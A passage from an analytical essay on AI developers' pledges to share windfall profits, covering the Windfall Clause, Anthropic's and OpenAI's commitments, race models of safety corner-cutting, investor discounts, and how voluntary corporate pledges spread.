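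The favourite might still sign if its owners valued a dollar given away at 95 cents, because its cost would fall to about $970 million. But its expected cost would be the same if the owners cared nothing for the cause and thought there was only a 5% chance that anyone could make them pay. A generous firm and a cynical one could therefore sign the same document and earn the same praise. The cynical firm's hope of avoiding payment is plausible, since Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, note that a firm with a windfall might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it.

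Bova and colleagues also model a race in which firms cut corners on safety to win. A Windfall Clause makes winning less valuable, so the firms take fewer risks. In this model, a trailing firm accepts any clause that the leader would accept, and some that the leader would refuse.

For example, suppose the leader in a two-firm race would run a 50% risk of a disaster that leaves both firms with nothing. Each firm values its own victory at 1, its rival's victory at 0.5, and a prize that goes entirely to charity at 0.4. If both firms agreed to give the whole prize away, the risk of disaster in the model would fall to zero. The leader's expected payoff would drop from 0.5 to 0.4, while the trailing firm's would rise from 0.25 to 0.4.

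Bova and colleagues find that a clause agreed early can leave every firm better off, but this result assumes that nobody yet knows who is ahead and that every firm has the same chance of winning, so the problem doesn't arise. They find that agreement is often easier still once every firm's strength is known, because a weaker clause can be enough to make the race safe, though the leader may refuse a stronger one. They also point out that if each firm knows only its own strength, a pledge gives rivals a hint about it. A firm that signs quickly might reveal that it doesn't expect to win.

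### Eight signatures out of ten

Suppose ten developers are competing and exactly one will win the windfall in the example above. Two have a 35% chance each, and the other eight have 3.75% each. The clause then has an expected cost of about $22.7 billion for each favourite and $2.4 billion for each long shot. If signing is worth $5 billion to each developer, the eight long shots sign and the two favourites refuse.

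| Who signs | Share of firms | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| The eight long shots | 80% | 30% |
| One favourite | 10% | 35% |
| Both favourites | 20% | 70% |
| The eight long shots and one favourite | 90% | 65% |

Eighty percent of developers would have promised to share their gains, but there would still be a 70% chance that the winner owed nothing. One favourite's signature would add more to the chance that the winner had promised to share than the signatures of all eight others combined.

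More praise for signatories might not help. Once the eight have signed, raising the benefit of signing from $5 billion to $20 billion doesn't increase coverage, because $20 billion is still less than a favourite would give up.

### Lessons from insurance and voluntary programmes

Insurance has a similar problem, which economists call adverse selection. If a health insurer charges everyone the same premium, its policies appeal most to people who expect to be ill. The insurer then has to raise the premium, which drives away more of its healthy customers. A sharing pledge similarly appeals most to firms that expect never to pay.

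The comparison with insurance is inexact, because an insurer struggles when customers know things about their health that it doesn't, whereas anyone can see roughly which AI developers are ahead. Pledges still attract developers who are unlikely to win if the public gives every signatory about the same credit. Governments, journalists and recruits could weaken this effect by giving a leading developer much more credit for signing than a company with no real chance of winning.

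Studies of voluntary environmental programmes give mixed support to the idea that the wrong firms join. In 2000 Andrew King and Michael Lenox, who study business strategy, published a study of Responsible Care, a code of conduct that the American chemical industry adopted after the deadly gas leak at Bhopal, India. Members reduced their pollution more slowly than non-members. In 2003 Lenox and Jennifer Nash compared programmes run by four trade associations and found that more polluting firms tended to join unless the programme could punish members that broke the rules. In terms of the formula, a low chance of being held to a promise attracts firms that don't plan to keep it.

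But firms with a lot to lose join too. Seema Arora and Timothy Cason found in 1995 that when the American government asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals, large firms with the greatest releases were the most likely to take part. A likely reason is that large firms have more of a reputation to protect, and the same may be true of leading AI developers.

### Why did two of the leaders promise the most?

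OpenAI and Anthropic have made pledges, but smaller laboratories such as Mistral and Safe Superintelligence seem to have made none. If cost alone decided who made pledges, the smaller laboratories should have gone first. Alphabet fits the theory better, since forecasters think it is the most likely to win and it has no pledge. There are too few companies to settle the matter.

A Windfall Clause costs a developer that is unlikely to win almost nothing unless it does win, but giving away 5% of its shares costs it 5% of its current value. Small laboratories therefore have no cheap way to copy Anthropic's fund. They could cheaply sign a Windfall Clause, but none has, perhaps because the promise would bring a small firm too little attention to justify even a small legal bill.

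**Founders' values.** Anthropic's seven founders own about a tenth of the company, so they gave up roughly $7 billion of the $70 billion in its fund, and other shareholders gave up the rest. If the founders keep their promise to give away 80% of their shares, only about $1.4 billion of that $7 billion is money they would have kept. Outside investors can't easily object, because the founders hold 50.1% of the general stockholder vote, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026).

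Anthropic announced its fund eight days before it publicly filed the prospectus for its stock listing. Jay Ritter, who studies stock market debuts at the University of Florida, told AP that the timing helped investors "know what they're buying" (Boston 25 News). Investors who bought in November could allow for the pledge in the price they paid, so the cost fell mainly on earlier owners. Those owners would have broken even if the pledge had raised the company's value by about 5%. Anthropic sold its shares for $83, about 6% above the top of its advertised range (Canelakes 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*). Nobody can tell how much of that 6%, if any, came from the pledge.

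The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026) cites a poll in which 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast. In another, 73% of voters opposed building data centres in their communities. This anger is directed mostly at well-known companies, so goodwill is worth more to a leader than to a start-up. A pledge might also make a government less likely to seize or heavily tax a winner, which matters only to a firm that might win. If the benefits of pledging rose as fast as the chance of winning, the developers least likely to win would not find it easier to promise.

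OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015, so the public had a claim on its success before it took the lead. Anthropic also made its early employees a more generous offer. Canelakes reports that the company gives three shares for every share that longer-serving staff donate, but only one for newer staff. TechCrunch's estimates, which Canelakes cites, put employees' pledges at about $23 billion and the match at about $53 billion, which would mean that roughly two-thirds of the pledged shares come from people on the better terms. Anthropic therefore made its most generous offer when its shares were worth much less, though it may have offered less later simply because it needed less help to attract recruits.

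Hostility can't be the whole explanation, because Alphabet and Meta face it too and have promised nothing. Neither was preparing to list its shares, and both have ordinary corporate structures that give directors less freedom to make huge gifts. Anthropic's planned listing probably explains why it made its pledge in October. The founders' values better explain the pledge's size, since a much smaller gift would also have earned good publicity.

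### Did OpenAI loosen its promise as its prospects rose?

Yes, and OpenAI's history fits the theory well. OpenAI capped its investors' returns in 2019, when AGI looked remote, and removed the cap in 2025, when it was one of the favourites to build AGI. The stake that replaced the cap is worth less to the public than the cap was only if OpenAI becomes extraordinarily rich, so OpenAI gave up the part of its promise whose expected cost had risen as its chances of building AGI improved.

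Another explanation is that OpenAI needed a great deal of money from investors, who generally prefer ordinary shares to capped ones. It may have been no more confident of winning than before.

OpenAI also had to give something up to remove the cap, because its non-profit and two state attorneys general had to accept the new terms. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) puts the foundation's holdings at the end of 2025 at about $140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to more shares, which are presumably the warrant it received in the restructuring. The public kept a claim on the gains from extreme success, though probably a much smaller one than the cap had promised.

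Anthropic did the reverse, making a large pledge when its prospects were already good. But only the first 5% is firm, and the optional additions are the part that would matter most if it became extremely rich. Both companies ended up with a firm promise about ordinary success and a weaker one about extraordinary success.

### How to tell a sincere pledge from a cheap one

An irrevocable gift to an independent body is good evidence that a donor's promise is sincere. It raises the chance of being held to the promise to nearly 100%, which costs a sincere donor nothing extra but leaves a donor who hopes to escape almost no way to do so. OpenAI's foundation is closer to such a gift than Anthropic's fund, which Anthropic still owns.

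Anthropic's founders could soon make their own promise harder to break by giving shares to charities instead of relying on a revocable pledge. Their shares are restricted for up to a year after the November prospectus, but Canelakes reports that they can release a portion after about 180 days, around mid-May 2027.

Terms that become stricter with success are harder to interpret. A favourite that binds itself to give away a rising share of its profits accepts a large expected cost. A company with a 0.1% chance of winning could promise 90% of its windfall at very little expected cost, so strict terms give outsiders almost no evidence of its sincerity. A promise can also cost a company little if it can't be enforced. Google featured its motto, "Don't Be Evil", in its 2004 prospectus, but the words weren't legally binding, and critics say it later abandoned them (Boston 25 News).

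When a company is unlikely to win, money it spends beforehand is better evidence of its intentions than a promise, because it bears the cost whether or not it wins. Anthropic has committed $200 million to studying and easing AI's effects on jobs, $150 million to a fellowship that places people at non-profits, and $50 million to a charitable fund for the San Francisco area. These total about 0.6% of the value of its public benefit fund when the company went public. The OpenAI Foundation gave away about $41 million in 2025, according to EconoTimes, or roughly 0.02% of the year-end value of its holdings. It has committed far more for 2026, but neither organisation has yet spent much relative to its wealth.

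Anthropic's board will also be tested if the share price rises. The shares closed at $87.64 on 23 November and would have to rise about 42%, to $124.50, to reach the first milestone for adding to the fund. At that price, the full 2% addition would be worth roughly $45 billion, but the board could add nothing.

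## Does promising to share make a developer more likely to lose?

Promising to share probably makes a developer more likely to lose, but only slightly. Investors pay less for a company that will give away part of its profits, and a company that raises less money can buy fewer chips. If this disadvantage were large, sharing pledges would defeat their purpose, because the winner would more often be a company that had promised nothing. OpenAI cited such a disadvantage when it dropped its cap on investors' returns, but Anthropic's stock market debut shows no obvious sign of one.

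### Why investors might prefer a firm that owes nothing

Suppose a developer has a 10% chance of building advanced AI, which would make it worth $550 billion. Otherwise it will be worth $50 billion. It pledges to give away a fifth of its value if it builds advanced AI, and nothing if it doesn't. These figures are invented.

| Outcome | Chance | Investors' value without the pledge | Investors' value with the pledge |
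|---|---|---|---|
| Builds advanced AI | 10% | $550 billion | $440 billion |
| Doesn't | 90% | $50 billion | $50 billion |
| Average | | $100 billion | $89 billion |

An investor who would have paid $10 billion for a tenth of the firm should now pay only $8.9 billion. To raise the full $10 billion, the firm would have to sell about 11.2% of itself.

The discount grows with the firm's chance of building advanced AI. If the same firm had only a 1% chance, the pledge would lower its value by 2% instead of 11%. The handicap therefore falls mainly on the likeliest winners, whose signatures add the most to coverage.

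O'Keefe and colleagues say a Windfall Clause needs, among other things, to be competitive, meaning that signatories can keep up with developers that haven't signed. They also say the clause may not be worth pursuing if it can't avoid creating perverse incentives.

The discount would shrink if investors expected governments to take part of any windfall anyway. In the example, if a government took a fifth of a non-signatory's $550 billion but nothing from a signatory, investors in either firm would get $440 billion.

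Taxes could also make the discount larger. The clause's brackets apply to profits before tax, so a 50% bracket and a 55% tax rate could together take more than 100% of each extra dollar of profit. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest releasing firms from their obligations if the combined burden exceeds a reasonable limit.

### Would paying in shares help?

The clause's designers suggested that a signatory could give the distributor shares instead of cash. The signatory could then sell new investors a special class of shares with a stronger claim to windfall profits than the distributor's.

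A former equity analyst objected to this in an online discussion of the proposal, arguing that it matters little whether a company owes cash or shares because it can easily swap one for the other. A firm that owes $1 billion in cash can sell $1 billion of new shares to pay it, and a firm that owes shares can buy back the same number from other investors. In the example above, if the firm gave the distributor a fifth of its shares when it built advanced AI, the other shareholders would own 80% of a $550 billion company, or $440 billion. They would have had the same amount if the firm had paid in cash.

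Giving new investors a senior claim doesn't help much either. They would get paid first if the company went bankrupt, but a bankrupt company has no windfall and owes the distributor nothing. The pledge reduces their returns only when the company does extremely well.

The firm could instead exempt new shares from the pledge. New investors would then have no reason to demand a discount, but the pledge would gradually disappear. In the analyst's example, a firm with 80 shares promises up to half its profits and then issues 10 exempt shares, which lowers the most it could owe from 50% to 44.4% of its profits.

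A start-up could go much further. Its three founders could sign the clause, and the company could then sell new shares, which are exempt from the pledge, to investors over several years and pay its staff in them. By the time the company lists on a stock exchange, the pledge might cover 1% of its shares, so the company would owe at most 0.5% of its profits. It could then sell a few more exempt shares and use the money to buy back the last of the original ones.

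A reply in the same discussion proposed a better design. When a firm signs, it could create a special class of shares that pay out only after everyone else has received a very large sum, and put them in a trust. The shares would be worth little at first. Because the trust would own them from the start, the promise would be much harder to dilute. But new investors would still expect to lose part of the windfall, so the discount would remain.

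The analyst also thought investors might not notice for a while. Many technology companies leave the cost of paying staff in shares out of their adjusted earnings, and investors often accept this. They might accept the same treatment of shares promised to charity just as readily.

### Have pledges hurt fundraising?

OpenAI is the clearest case, because its promise limited what investors could earn from extreme success. As a non-profit, it had raised about $137 million in cash donations. In 2019 it presented its new capped-profit company as a way to raise more money while still serving its mission. That year the company raised over $100 million, then another $1 billion from Microsoft. The capped structure helped OpenAI raise much more than it had through donations.

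OpenAI's structure was less suited to raising money than an ordinary company's. In 2019 OpenAI thought it would need about $10 billion to build AGI. By December 2024 its rivals were investing hundreds of billions. OpenAI (2024) said that investors wanted to back it but, at that scale, needed "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". It wanted to raise money on the same terms as other companies in the field.

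Investors put in $6.6 billion earlier that year despite the cap, in what Fortune (2024) described as the largest venture capital round in history. But Reuters reported at the time that OpenAI had promised those investors it would remove the cap within two years, according to ITPro's *OpenAI is shifting to a for-profit corporate structure*. If so, they may have invested that much because they expected the cap to be removed, and the round doesn't show that they were happy with it.

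In a letter to employees the following May, Altman wrote that the company needed hundreds of billions of dollars and might eventually need trillions (OpenAI, 2025). Investors could instead have put their money into OpenAI's competitors, most of which had no cap.

OpenAI had an interest in blaming its investors, because it needed to persuade the public and two attorneys general that the change was necessary. Investors also had complaints besides the cap, and those in two funding rounds could reportedly demand tens of billions of dollars back if OpenAI didn't free itself from the non-profit's control in time. This makes it hard to tell how much money the cap alone cost the company.

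Investors did accept a different kind of pledge in October 2025, when the foundation received its 26% stake. Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, pointed out that the non-profit would have major resources before AGI arrived. But *The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era* called the removal of the profit caps an enormous loss that the foundation's extra shares would only slightly offset. Investors have more reason to resist a cap than a stake, because they are often betting on extreme success, and a cap would limit their gains from it.

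The evidence from Anthropic is more encouraging. The company had raised $141 billion by the time it published its prospectus, according to Mowshowitz. Most of that money probably came in before it announced its fund, so its stock market debut in November was the first big test.

In September, Anthropic sought a valuation of $2 trillion, about twice the $965 billion of its last private round, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). It listed at about $1.5 trillion, a quarter less than it had sought. A 5% gift can explain only a small part of that drop. Ten days after the fund was announced, some estimates were as high as $2 trillion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). Anthropic's growth had also slowed over the summer, which probably mattered more than the gift.

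Anthropic's listing still raised about $80 billion. SpaceX had raised about $86 billion in June, four months before Musk promised shares to children. The two companies differ in too many ways for a fair comparison, but Anthropic had no trouble finding buyers. Its new shareholders also accepted having almost no say in how the company is run, so they may have been willing to accept unfavorable terms to own part of a leading developer. A weaker company might find it harder to attract buyers.

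Even if the fund lowered the share price by 5%, Anthropic would have raised about $4 billion less. That is about 0.5% of the roughly $800 billion that Mowshowitz estimates the company has committed to spend on computing power. The founders' promise to give away 80% of their own shares costs other investors nothing. A 5% pledge therefore looks like a very small handicap for a company in Anthropic's position, though nobody has tried to raise money under a full Windfall Clause.

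### Would chief executives race harder?

A pledge could also change what a company's leaders gain by winning. A critic of the Windfall Clause argued in an online essay that the winning company's chief executive might end up controlling the pledged money. A founder who runs an ordinary company might own a tenth of its profits, but under the clause the same person might decide how to spend half of them.

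The executive couldn't spend the money on personal luxuries. But very rich people often have political causes, and a fund of trillions of dollars for those causes might be worth nearly as much to them as owning the money, which would make winning more attractive.

Losing would also become harder for chief executives to accept. Most have money in the stock market, so they would normally gain a little if a rival became enormously valuable. The clause would reduce those gains and let the rival spend the money on causes the loser might hate. On this view, the pledge would intensify the race, even though it is meant to calm it.

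This would be a fair objection to a clause that let executives choose where the money goes. The proposal would instead send the money to a separate distributor. The critic replied that no company had set up a legally binding trust of this kind, and that executives would have a lot of influence over its design. A company's board may not restrain them much, because many founders have special voting shares or fill their boards with friends.

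Anthropic's fund comes closest of the existing pledges to what the critic feared, because co-founders will hold three of its four management posts. The OpenAI Foundation is at least legally separate from the company, and Musk's gift to children avoids the problem.

To solve this, the critic proposed that firms name their beneficiaries in advance, preferably the same ones. If every developer had promised its windfall to a fund that paid everyone in the world equally, a chief executive would have much less reason to fear a rival winning.

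### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built the original model of the race in which firms cut corners on safety to win. Bova and colleagues, who added the Windfall Clause to it, use these quantities:

| Symbol | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| $n$ | Number of firms | How many are racing |
| $c$ | Capability | How fast a firm could go without precautions, from 0 to a maximum of $\mu$ |
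| $s$ | Safety | The chance that a firm's AI doesn't cause a disaster, from 0 to 1 |
| $e$ | Enmity | How bad a rival's victory is, from 0 (as good as winning) to 1 (as bad as a disaster) |
| $\tau$ | Pledged share | The part of the winner's prize that goes to good causes |
| $d$ | Donation enmity | How bad it is for the prize to go to those causes, on the same scale as $e$ |

Each firm's score is its capability minus its safety, $c - s$, and the firm with the highest score wins. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A safe victory is worth 1 to a winner that keeps its prize, and a rival's safe victory is worth $1 - e$. When $e$ is 0.5, a firm values a rival's safe victory half as much as winning safely and keeping its prize, but still well above a disaster.

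When one firm cuts safety, its rivals face pressure to cut it too. Real developers feel a similar pressure. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company will lose to rivals unless it gets AI to help build better AI.

A pledge reduces this pressure by making winning and losing more alike. If the winner gives everything away to causes both firms like, it hardly matters to either firm who wins, so neither has much reason to take risks to get there first.

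Bova and colleagues start with two firms, a maximum capability of 2 and an enmity of 0.5. Without a pledge, the model's formulas give a 23% risk of disaster when the firms know each other's capabilities during the race. Each firm expects a payoff of about 0.58 before it knows who is ahead. If both pledge the whole prize, the risk falls to zero and each expects $1 - d$, so both gain from a full pledge if $d$ is below about 0.4.

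The limit rises as the race becomes more dangerous. With five firms, the same formulas give a 45% risk of disaster without a pledge, and firms would accept a full pledge with $d$ as high as 0.67. That is above their enmity of 0.5, so they would sign even if they would rather a rival won and kept the money than give their own winnings to those causes.

The limit on $d$ falls when firms know less. Armstrong and colleagues found that the race is safest when nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own. With two firms and the same settings, firms that know this little would take full precautions without a pledge, so a pledge couldn't make them safer. They would accept a full pledge only if $d$ were 0.25 or lower.

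### Signing once the leader is known

Bova and colleagues call a clause "late" if firms agree to it after learning each other's capabilities. The leader may still want to sign, because winning safely and sharing the gains can be worth more to it than keeping all the gains from a dangerous win.

Suppose the leader would take only enough precautions to have a 20% chance of avoiding disaster, and $d$ is 0.2. In the model, the smallest pledge that makes the race completely safe is

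$$\tau = \frac{1 - s}{1 - d\,s} = \frac{0.8}{0.96} \approx 0.83$$

The leader would give away 83% of its prize, but its expected payoff would rise from 0.20 to 0.83. In this example it would accept such a deal even if $d$ were as high as 0.83.

A leader that is far ahead has no such reason to sign. If its capability lead is at least $e$, it can win while taking full precautions, and the pledge would only cost it money. Bova and colleagues also expect a leader that signed a strong clause early to want a weaker one once it knows it is ahead. But they find that it would usually still prefer the original clause to none, which they take as a sign that firms won't abandon their promises.

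But these results assume that every competitor has signed. In the version Bova and colleagues propose, the pledge takes effect only if every firm signs (an assurance clause), so the firms are choosing between a race in which everyone has pledged and one in which nobody has. We can infer little from this about a race in which Anthropic has signed and Alphabet hasn't.

### When only one firm has signed

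Bova and colleagues didn't publish results for that case, so the figures below come from a new calculation that extends their model. Two firms know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by $\Delta$. Each firm's pledge binds it whether or not the other firm has signed.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without letting the runner-up overtake it. If the leader's safety is $s$, the runner-up has to lower its own safety to $s - \Delta$ to catch up. The leader can therefore raise $s$ until the runner-up is indifferent between losing and cutting its safety to win.

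With no pledges, the runner-up gets $s - \Delta$ if it wins and $(1-e)s$ if it loses. Setting these equal gives Armstrong and colleagues' result:

$$s - \Delta = (1-e)s \quad\Rightarrow\quad s = \frac{\Delta}{e}$$

If only the leader has signed, the runner-up would still keep everything by winning. But losing is now less bad, because the leader gives away a share $\tau$:

$$s - \Delta = \big[(1-\tau)(1-e) + \tau(1-d)\big]s \quad\Rightarrow\quad s = \frac{\Delta}{e - \tau(e-d)}$$

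If only the runner-up has signed, losing is as bad as before, but winning is worth less because it would have to give away part of the prize:

$$(1-\tau d)(s-\Delta) = (1-e)s \quad\Rightarrow\quad s = \frac{(1-\tau d)\Delta}{e - \tau d}$$

If both have signed, both changes apply, and $s = (1-\tau d)\Delta / \big((1-\tau)e\big)$. Safety can't go above 1 in any of these cases, so a larger result means full safety.

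The table uses $e = 0.5$, $d = 0.2$ and $\Delta = 0.1$. The payoffs are for a full pledge, and the last column shows a pledge of 26%, the size of the OpenAI Foundation's stake.

| Who has signed | Leader's safety, full pledge | Leader's payoff | Runner-up's payoff | Leader's safety, 26% pledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Runner-up only | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.21 |
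| Leader only | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Both | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.26 |

In this example, each firm is better off signing, whether or not the other signs. The leader doubles its payoff by signing alone, because the gain from a safer race outweighs the money it gives away. The leader's pledge also improves safety much more than the runner-up's.

The result depends on both firms liking the causes. If $d$ were 0.4, signing a full pledge alone would lower the leader's payoff from 0.20 to 0.15, although both firms would still gain if they signed together. When $e$ is 0.5, the leader gains from signing alone only if $d$ is below a third.

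The safety gains in the last column are less encouraging. If the leader signs alone, a 26% pledge raises its safety from 0.20 to only 0.24, and a 5% pledge would raise it to 0.21. Pledges as small as today's do very little to slow a race in this model.

A pledge by the leader alone can make the race more dangerous. If $d$ is larger than $e$, the runner-up would rather the leader kept the money than gave it to the pledged causes, so the pledge gives the runner-up more reason to win. With $d$ at 0.6, the leader's safety falls from 0.20 to 0.17. A rival government might react this way if it saw the causes the leader had promised to fund as foreign interference.

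That figure also depends on the leader still wanting to win. If the leader dislikes the causes as much as the runner-up does, it values its own safe victory at only 0.4 and the runner-up's at 0.5. It might then prefer to take full precautions and let the runner-up win with a safety of just under 0.9. In that case the pledge would lead the developer to lose by choice, although a firm that felt this way probably wouldn't sign a full pledge.

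The same method gives a rough test of the worry about chief executives. Suppose both firms pledge everything, and each chief executive values the causes he would choose as much as keeping the money. If the rival's causes seem 70% as bad as a disaster, the leader's safety is $0.1 / 0.7$, or about 0.14, which is lower than with no pledges. If both firms instead name the same well-liked causes in advance, the race is completely safe. The choice of beneficiaries can therefore matter as much as the size of the pledge.

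### What the model leaves out

The model fixes each firm's capability before the race begins and leaves out investors. The more capable firm wins in every row of the table, so the model can't show whether a pledge could make a developer poorer and therefore more likely to lose.

The model also treats promises as certain to be kept. If the runner-up sees only a 50% chance that the leader will pay, a full pledge has the same effect on the runner-up's choice as a 50% pledge. If the leader signed alone, its safety would then be 0.29 instead of 0.50.

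Several firms might also share the market. Losing would then be less disastrous, so firms would have less reason to cut corners, but a firm that pledged to share would also have less to give away. Bova and colleagues say that cases with several winners, or with competitors other than firms, still need work. States are an especially hard case, because a promise to share profits won't do much to reassure a government that fears its rival's military power.

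A pledge can lose its safety benefit if it raises the leader's cost of capital. In the example, the leader's full pledge raises its safety from 0.20 to 0.50 if its advantage stays at 0.1. But the pledge may also make investors less generous to the leader, and the unsigned runner-up could use its extra money to close part of the gap. If the gap shrinks to 0.04, the leader's safety falls back to 0.20 and the pledge has made the race no safer. If the runner-up pulls ahead, it can win without owing anyone a share.

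## Do promises by some firms change what other firms do?

Promises by some firms sometimes change what others do, but companies copy each other's pledges more readily than each other's conduct. If pledges to share AI's gains spread on their own, the first firm to build advanced AI would be less likely to be uncommitted, even without government action. O'Keefe and colleagues, who designed the Windfall Clause, hoped for something like this. They argued that signing it would strengthen an emerging norm of developing AI only for good, and that promoting it might lead people to explore other solutions, including taxes.

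### How a pledge could reach an outsider

The simplest way for one firm's promise to influence other firms is imitation. Alphabet's directors could notice that Anthropic gave 5% of its shares to a fund and still raised about $80 billion a month later, and decide that a similar gift would be safe.

Staff and customers can also push a company to match a rival. In 2018 several thousand Google employees protested its work on a Pentagon drone project, and Google let the contract lapse. Investors could come to expect a pledge, especially if they think it makes a heavy tax less likely. Lawmakers could copy a pledge into a statute, which would bind companies that had refused to sign.

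States are also subject to customary international law, which can bind a government that has promised nothing. But a state that objects clearly and consistently while the custom is forming, known as a persistent objector, stays exempt. In 1951 the International Court of Justice ruled for Norway in a fishing dispute with Britain, partly because Norway had always opposed the rule on bays that Britain wanted to apply. If forty countries made a custom of pooling their taxes on AI profits, the United States and China, the two countries where the winner is most likely to be based, could stay out by objecting from the start.

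### How norms tip

In 1998 the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink described how norms, or shared standards of proper behaviour, spread among states. First, campaigners persuade a few governments to adopt a norm, usually by working through an organisation such as the Red Cross. Once enough governments have adopted it, others follow quickly, even if nobody at home is asking them to, because they want to look legitimate, fit in with their peers and think well of themselves. Eventually people take the norm for granted and stop arguing about it.

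Votes for women followed this pattern. Campaigners needed more than 80 years, from the Seneca Falls convention of 1848 until 1930, to persuade 20 countries to let women vote. About 48 more countries did so in the next 20 years.

Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that norms rarely reach a tipping point before about a third of states have adopted them, though they concede that nobody has explained why tipping happens. Which states join also matters. They call a state critical if the norm can't achieve its purpose without that state, such as a major producer of landmines in the campaign to ban them. Sixty states supported that ban by May 1997, and 124 had joined by December.

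Three of 13 leading developers in the United States and China (23%) have made sharing pledges. A one-third rule doesn't mean much with so few developers, and the theory behind it is about states. The idea of a critical member is more useful, and Alphabet is the obvious one.

The landmine campaign could succeed in part, because the ban protected people in the countries that joined even though the United States refused to. But if Alphabet is the only AI developer without a pledge and it ends up with the gains, the other developers' pledges will pay out nothing.

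Clear norms also spread more easily. The three existing pledges differ in size, form and beneficiaries, so a company that wanted to follow them would have no common standard to copy and could call almost any gift a match.

### What happened to chemical companies that didn't sign

The chemical industry's Responsible Care code is useful for studying whether promises influence firms that didn't make them, because the government measured pollution at both members' and non-members' plants. The industry's trade association adopted the code in 1989, after polls showed that most people didn't distinguish one chemical company from another. The code contained more than 100 management practices but set no pollution targets. Members graded their own progress, and the association had never expelled anyone for failing to comply.

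King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, followed 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business. Only 130 firms were members at the start and 160 at the end, but they owned about a third of the plants.

Members improved more slowly than non-members, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between firms, so the safer conclusion is that members did no better. Non-members did improve faster after 1990 than before, while members did not. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped by directing public attention to the companies that hadn't joined.

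If so, the code changed outsiders more than insiders, which is what supporters of sharing pledges would want. But this is only one possible reading, because new federal rules on hazardous air pollution were also being introduced in the 1990s, and they applied to everyone.

A later study, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, covered 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. In its raw figures, members' toxic air pollution relative to plant size fell by 11.8% a year in the 1990s, while non-members' fell by only 2.6%. This suggests that non-members weren't cutting pollution faster than members, which makes the earlier reading harder to accept.

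Firms choose whether to join, so comparing members with non-members doesn't isolate the effect of membership. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger therefore predicted each plant's membership partly from conditions at the same firm's other plants. For example, local pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey might persuade the whole company to join, but it wouldn't directly reduce pollution at a Dow plant in Louisiana. Using this method, they found that membership did not reduce pollution. In several versions of the analysis, it raised air pollution by 7% to 9%, enough to cancel about a year of the industry's normal progress.

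The programme later added outside checks. *“Bluewashing” the Firm?* (Berliner and Prakash, 2014) summarises a study which found that members polluted less than non-members after this change. A promise may therefore change a firm's conduct when someone checks it, even where an unchecked promise doesn't, but this finding is about the firms that joined, not other firms.

### Copying the signature

Berliner and Prakash studied the United Nations Global Compact, a set of principles on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption. A company joins by sending a letter from its chief executive, and the UN removes it only if it goes years without filing a report about itself.

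Berliner and Prakash compared 42 American members of the UN Global Compact with the other firms in a group of 2,950 between 2000 and 2010, using scores from a ratings company. After joining, members improved by about 1.5 standard deviations, relative to non-members, on measures such as having a recycling programme or a human rights policy. They also got worse by about 0.7 standard deviations on measures of harm, such as hazardous waste and labour abuses. Berliner and Prakash conclude that members took the cheap steps and avoided the expensive ones.

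A technical step in the same study gives better evidence about outsiders. Firms were more likely to join if more companies in their sector had joined by the previous year, both in the United States and in seven other countries. So membership spread by imitation, though it seems to have done little for the people it was meant to help.

Thrall (2021) is more positive about the compact, finding that its members were more likely to answer publicly when campaigners accused them of abusing human rights. That is a change in behaviour, though a company can answer without fixing the problem.

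Customers can spread a promise too. ISO 14001 is an international standard for how a company manages its effects on the environment, and outside auditors certify companies that meet it. By the end of 2009, more than 220,000 sites in over 150 countries had a certificate. In *Racing to the Bottom?*, Prakash and Potoski (2006) followed 108 countries for seven years and found that trade encouraged adoption in countries whose main export markets had already adopted the standard.

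Investors had a similar effect. According to *Investing Up*, foreign investment was associated with more certificates only when it came from countries where the standard was already common. The total amount of investment made no difference. A norm of sharing gains might spread in the same way if most of an AI company's investors already expected companies to share.

Two problems weaken this evidence. Liston-Heyes and Heyes found substantial publication bias in research on exporters (*Is there evidence for export-led adoption of ISO 14001?*). Journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect, which usually makes the effect look larger than it is. Studies also disagree about whether certified plants pollute less.

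The comparison with AI is also weak because AI buyers have fewer suppliers to choose from. A car maker has plenty, so it can demand a certificate from them. A bank that wants the best AI model has only a few, and it probably won't accept a worse model just because the developer gives more to charity.

### The Giving Pledge

In 2010 Bill Gates and Warren Buffett started asking billionaires to promise at least half their wealth to charity. Their Giving Pledge isn't legally binding, and signers don't have to publish accounts.

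Compliance with the Giving Pledge has been poor. The Institute for Policy Studies, a think tank that campaigns against extreme wealth, found that only eight of the 22 signatories who had died had kept their promise. Just one living couple from the original 57 American signatories, John and Laura Arnold, had given away half their wealth, according to Fortune (2026). George Soros, who never signed, has given away 76% of his wealth by Forbes's count, compared with 30% for Warren Buffett, who did.

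The pledge hasn't spread much either. In 2010, about 14% of American billionaires had signed it. Fifteen years later the share was nearly 13%, The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports, even though the number of signatories worldwide had risen to 256. New billionaires appeared at least as fast as new signatures, and some signatories are no longer billionaires. The pledge hasn't made signing normal among the very rich, though it may have raised billions for global problems and encouraged donors to work together, as its defenders say.

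### How AI safety promises spread

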